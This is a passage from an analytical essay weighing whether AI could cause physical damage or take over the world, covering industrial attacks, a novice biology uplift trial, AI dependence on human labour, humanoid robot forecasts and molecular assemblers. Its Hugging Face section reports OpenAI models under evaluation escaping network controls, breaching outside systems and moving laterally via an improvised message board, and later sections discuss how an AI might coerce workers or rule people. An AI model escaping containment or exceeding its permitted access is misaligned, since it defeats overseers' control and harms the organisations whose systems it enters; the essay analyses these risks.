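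Monterrey is evidence that AI can help an attacker find a target, but not that it can wreck one. Recognizing an industrial gateway takes general knowledge, which models have plenty of. Damaging a particular plant also takes knowledge of that plant, such as how its operators have set up the safety devices and which parts they have replaced. Some of those facts may be in the plant's own computers, but others may be known only to its staff.

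People have already used computer-controlled equipment to do physical damage. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing floods and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security. The incidents show that attackers can do harm through industrial equipment without a robot, though all the damage was local and repairable.

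### The Hugging Face intrusion

All the successful AI attacks in these tests took place on networks built by the testers, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into real networks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also entered systems belonging to users of other organisations, including a customer of Modal Labs.

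The intrusion counts against the idea that a closed network is enough to contain an AI. Munkittrick wrote that if Skynet had started on a closed network, it would have been trapped there. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, and they got out anyway. A network with no physical link to the outside would have been harder to leave, but also less useful to the people running it.

An incident during an OpenAI evaluation also weakens the argument that people would notice a dangerous AI in time, because staff received a warning and misjudged it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios reports that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

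The intrusion is not evidence of physical damage or of an attempt to cause any. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate it as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI says the models were trying to solve the evaluation they had been given. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered its public models or datasets, and that it closed the routes they had used and rebuilt the affected machines. Taking control of a chemical plant would also be much harder than breaking into a company that stores data, because the intruder would have to understand the chemical process as well as the network.

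The main model involved was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy test. Models of similar size can differ in skill, but this suggests that a model that fails a hard test may still be able to break into a real company.

### Knowledge and tacit skill

An AI can also tell someone how to do something. The person then provides the eyes, hands, equipment and intention, and the AI perceives only what that person describes or photographs.

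In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques.

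Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. With so few successes, this is far from proof that AI made no difference. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

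Other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. After low success rates weakened the planned analysis, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all.

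Part of the difficulty was tacit skill, which people have but can't fully put into words. A beginner may read in a written method to mix a liquid gently, but not exactly how hard to press with the thumb, because that depends on the tool, the liquid and the beginner's own hand. The beginner has to try, look at the result and adjust. Physical Intelligence makes the same point about robots in its comparison with violin lessons. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows some of what a text leaves out.

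Speech limits how much an adviser can convey about physical movement. If a hand has twenty joints with ten possible settings each, specifying one posture takes about 66 bits, and specifying ten postures a second takes about 660 bits a second. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second. Real movements are smooth and partly predictable, so they need fewer bits, but spoken advice still can't guide every joint as it moves. Practice also takes time, however good the advice is. If it takes a week to see from the cells whether a step worked, a person can make only eight attempts in a row in eight weeks.

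Neither limit makes tacit skill impossible to acquire. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it depends heavily on practised technique, yet more than half of those without AI managed it. Participants had more trouble with a task that required analysis of genetic sequences, on which the models often gave wrong answers. A better model could correct those errors. Beginners could also learn to use the models better, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture and the model had only their words to go on.

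There seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026, so the result is weak reassurance about current ones. But the trial left out some of the difficulties people would face in practice, since participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

The trial tested beginners, but the assistants Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind could be trained biologists, who already have the tacit skill. Such people are harder to find. If one person in 1,000 had the right training, one in 10,000 would agree to help, and training and willingness were unrelated, one person in 10 million would qualify, or about seven in a country of 70 million. An AI would have to reach one of them without alarming anyone else. Laboratory robots could do some of the work instead, but the robots in Ginkgo's experiment with GPT-5 still needed staff.

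## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

The staff in Ginkgo's laboratory are a tiny part of the workforce that AI depends on. Many more people build and repair the power stations, chip factories and data centres that every model needs. Some writers conclude that an AI would be foolish to destroy humanity, because it would be destroying itself. The argument runs like this:

1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply.
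2. Robots cannot replace those people.
3. So an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them, so it would keep people alive.

The first premise is true today. AI Impacts, which sets out a version of the argument, estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain in which only a few companies, often in different countries, can do each step.

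How soon the AI would stop is less certain. Suppose it ran on one chip in every hundred and kept the rest as spares. If each chip lasted six years, the supply would in theory last 600 years. The real figure would be far lower, because stored electronics also decay and the power supply would probably fail first. But a small data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, and the AI could use that time to build what it lacked. One reader of AI Impacts' post complained that it leaves out partial solutions like this, which an AI that wanted to survive would look for.

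In reply to a similar objection, AI Impacts argues that the AI would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people would notice, since a chip factory is much harder to hide than a bad intention. This is a good reply as long as people do the work. If companies give these jobs to AI to save money, the AI will be able to practice the skills openly.

### Whether the AI has to survive

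Even if the first three steps are right, they give a reason to hold back only to a careful AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts also points out that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI could also wrongly believe that it would survive, or help a person who wanted to destroy the world and didn't care about the supply of chips.

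Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives a different reason why an AI trying to wipe out humanity would have to manage without people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To kill the survivors as well, the AI would have to keep working after the society that supplied it had collapsed. It would also need to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

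His standard is complete extinction, so a disaster that killed eight billion people and left 800,000 alive would not count. The team studied only nuclear war, disease and climate change.

A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control of humanity could keep its human workers until it had built their replacements. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, also thinks that AI systems could take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. An AI's need for human workers therefore doesn't protect people from an AI that rules them instead of killing them.

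### What a self-sustaining industry has to do

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. It would first have to repair and eventually replace everything it runs on. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. Later, it would have to find new materials as old sources ran out.

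She would like someone to map how many people each of these steps needs, which nobody seems to have done. The division of work today is roughly this:

| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Drill and drive lorries at some large mines; control furnaces and chemical plants | Plan blasts, fix machinery, run most small mines |
| Making chips | Carry silicon wafers between machines; print and etch circuits | Repair and fine-tune the machines, and build new ones |
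| Supplying electricity | Balance the grid from second to second | Mend lines, replace worn parts, deliver much of the fuel |
| Running data centres | Share work among computers; control the cooling | Swap failed parts, lay cables |
| Transport | Drive taxis in some cities; move containers in some ports | Drive most lorries, crew ships, load and unload |
| Making robots | Cut metal, weld, place components on circuit boards | Fit wiring, assemble joints, trace faults |
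| Construction | Very little | Nearly everything |

People do most of the repairs, although machines do much of the routine work. Fortune describes electricians, utility crews and other field workers as essential to running power grids and data centres. A chip factory may run for days with hardly anyone touching the product, but it stops if a pump fails and nobody repairs it.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know details such as which setting prevents which fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that an AI that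 learns quickly could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first argument is weaker for the thousands of less profitable products that chip factories rely on, such as seals and cleaning fluids. For those, she expects general-purpose robots to do the work.

Lee also points out that the jobs are scattered. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the work that its machines can't. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If the number is 50 million and machines took over 99 per cent of the work, AI would still need 500,000 people. Machines would have to do 99.998 per cent of the work to reduce that to 1,000 people.

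The number matters because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce a few thousand people, but hardly tens of millions. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do everything themselves, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become fully self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They agree that one sign to watch is how quickly humanoid robots improve and increase in number.

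### From 60,000 robots to a billion

The market research firm Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship nearly 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026, almost three times as many as in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. That forecast looks slightly high. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecast just over 50,000. Counterpoint had counted about 38,000 by the end of September, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Manufacturers would have to ship about 22,000 in the last quarter to reach 60,000.

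Other counts are much higher. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide figure. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) projects that China will produce over 100,000 in 2026. The firms may define a humanoid differently. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank has raised its forecast for shipments in China twice this year, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000.

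An error of this size makes little difference over the long run. If shipments start at S and multiply by g every year, the number of years to reach one billion a year is

n = ln(1,000,000,000/S) / ln g

From 60,000, one billion is about 14 doublings away, which takes about nine years if shipments triple annually. Starting from 120,000 would save less than eight months. The growth rate matters far more:

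| Growth in shipments | Shipments in 2030 | Year they reach one billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling every year | 4.9 million | 2035 |
| Doubling every year | 960,000 | 2040 |
| 71 per cent a year | 510,000 | 2044 |
| Doubling every two years | 240,000 | 2054 |

The figure of 510,000 for 2030 is a forecast from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). If IDC is right, the near-tripling in 2026 won't be repeated every year through 2030. New industries often grow fastest when they are small, because a single large order can double the total.

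### Why shipments don't measure labour

Most of these robots do little useful work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, but it may count robots hired out for shows as commercial. In December, IT之家 reports, Counterpoint still described the factory and warehouse robots as at the proof-of-concept stage.

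If each of those 4,000 robots worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do five hours of human work a day. Together they would replace 2,500 people on eight-hour shifts, but only at tasks they could do reliably.

Robots also wear out. If they last five years, keeping a billion of them in service would take 200 million new ones a year. Lee worries about robots that go back to the factory after a week because a motor in the elbow has worn down. At that rate, a billion robots would need 52 billion repairs a year, and robots would have to do them.

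Humanoid shipments can also understate progress in automation. Lee expects that a cheaper machine bolted to the floor, with a person nearby to carry parts to it, will usually beat a humanoid, so automation could advance a long way with few humanoids. But he takes the continued need for someone to carry parts as a sign that people would remain essential.

### What could stop the growth

Shortages of particular materials could limit production of a billion robots a year, but the total weight of material would not. At 60 kg each, the robots would weigh 60 million tonnes, a small fraction of the steel the world makes annually. But if the motors in each robot contained 2 kg of rare-earth magnets, a billion robots would need 2 million tonnes of magnets, several times today's annual output. Designers could use motors without these magnets, but such motors are usually heavier for the same force.

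Every billion robots drawing 500 watts each around the clock would use 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates. Supplying that would take a great deal of new generating capacity, but it is well within physical limits. Manufacturers already make more than a billion smartphones a year, so a small computer for every robot is clearly feasible. Running the large models that direct the robots is a harder problem, because they need the most advanced chips. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes those chips.

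Factories also take time to build. If a new one takes two years and output triples annually, the industry must always be building for nine times its present output. A forecast that was too high would leave many factories empty, so investors may be reluctant to pay for them.

Somebody also has to buy the robots. Smart Analytics Global expects robot sales to bring in about $1.6 billion in 2026, or roughly $27,000 per robot. Buying a billion robots a year at that price would cost $27 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's economic output. Sales on that scale would require robots to be much cheaper, or their work to be worth far more than it is now.

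### The case for fast growth

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that growth could become very fast once machines can build more machines without human labour. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers and companies more productive and moving office workers into manual jobs. Then robots take over the physical work, and a network of factories, mines and power stations, rather than a single robot, could build a copy of itself. Finally, extremely small machines do the building.

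They estimate the speed of the second stage by comparing the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it makes in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. (Davidson and Hadshar print billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that output were new factories and equipment, the total would double in

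5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

They think AI management could cut the doubling time to about a year. That estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that supply the factories, which generally need more capital for each dollar of output. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a later interview from the same research group, Forethought, partly addresses this omission. It describes a calculation using input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The result is again roughly one doubling a year if labour costs nothing.

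Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it works day and night and is as skilled as the best workers. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year and repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years because the robots would need new factories, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the human engineers and managers.

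The estimate's weak point is the factor of six. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does five-eighths of a worker's job. It would earn $25,000 a year, so it would have to last four years to repay $100,000, even if it needed no repairs. The estimate therefore applies to robots that can do any physical job as well as a person, and it is not a forecast of when such robots will exist.

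After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled one to five times. If robot costs halved after every three doublings, and each of the first three took a year, the next three would take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each. Any number of doublings would take less than six years in total, so growth would speed up until it reached a physical limit.

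The limit they consider is energy. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would power 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Their middle estimate is that robots would be doubling every few hours by the time they reached that limit. Their most aggressive estimate is less than a second, which is absurd for anything made in a factory and shows that such curves mean little when extended across 30 doublings. They put more weight on comparisons with living things. Fruit flies, which have brains and can move about, can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. They admit that one kind of equipment could hold back everything else if its cost fell more slowly.

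### The case for slow deployment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it and getting people to adopt those products, each of which takes its own time. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Factory owners, for example, took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because their buildings were laid out around a single steam engine and had to be redesigned.

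Lee has seen the same thing with simple robots. Six years ago he watched delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits limited its expansion.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI need not resemble earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. That is logically correct, but it gives no reason to expect any particular speed. Cotra objects more specifically that the companies that make chips and AI models sell mostly to other businesses, face little regulation and like new technology. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the machines were good enough. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson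 and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. Such governments could ignore objections that would stop a factory elsewhere.

The two sides partly describe different periods. Davidson and Hadshar begin their timeline when robots can do all physical work, while most of Narayanan and Kapoor's delays come earlier, when people still have to buy robots, license them and make room for them. Industry could therefore change slowly for decades and then very fast. The evidence for the slow period is much better because it comes from technologies that people have adopted. No industry has ever run without human labour, so the case for the fast period rests on calculation and comparisons with animals.

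### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

A much smaller kind of machine might avoid the need for mines and robot factories. Some stories about AI end with machines like the "assemblers" that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Assemblers would be the size of large molecules and would build things by joining molecules piece by piece. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler.

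Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction depends on all the nearby atoms, so an assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen at once. Its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

In letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that links amino acids into proteins in an order set by the cell's genes. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water, more like a factory with conveyor belts.

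Smalley's objections can't rule out all tiny self-copying machines, because a bacterium is one, about a thousandth of a millimetre across. But cells don't use Drexler's dry chemistry and aren't machines that can build nearly anything, and nobody has built the general machine he described. A bacterium makes more bacteria from a fairly narrow range of chemicals that it has to find around it. Biologists can alter its genes so that it also makes a useful protein, but that is a long way from building a chip or a motor.

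Small replicators also run short of materials and energy, as factories do. A bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth in a little over 44 hours, but the bacteria run out of food first.

Cotra won't assign a very low probability to the idea that a superintelligent AI could invent something like this, perhaps by directing people and robots in biology laboratories. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but thinks it might take decades. The AI would have to make and test its designs to learn how they behaved. Until the first one worked, it would still depend on the same laboratories, power stations and people.
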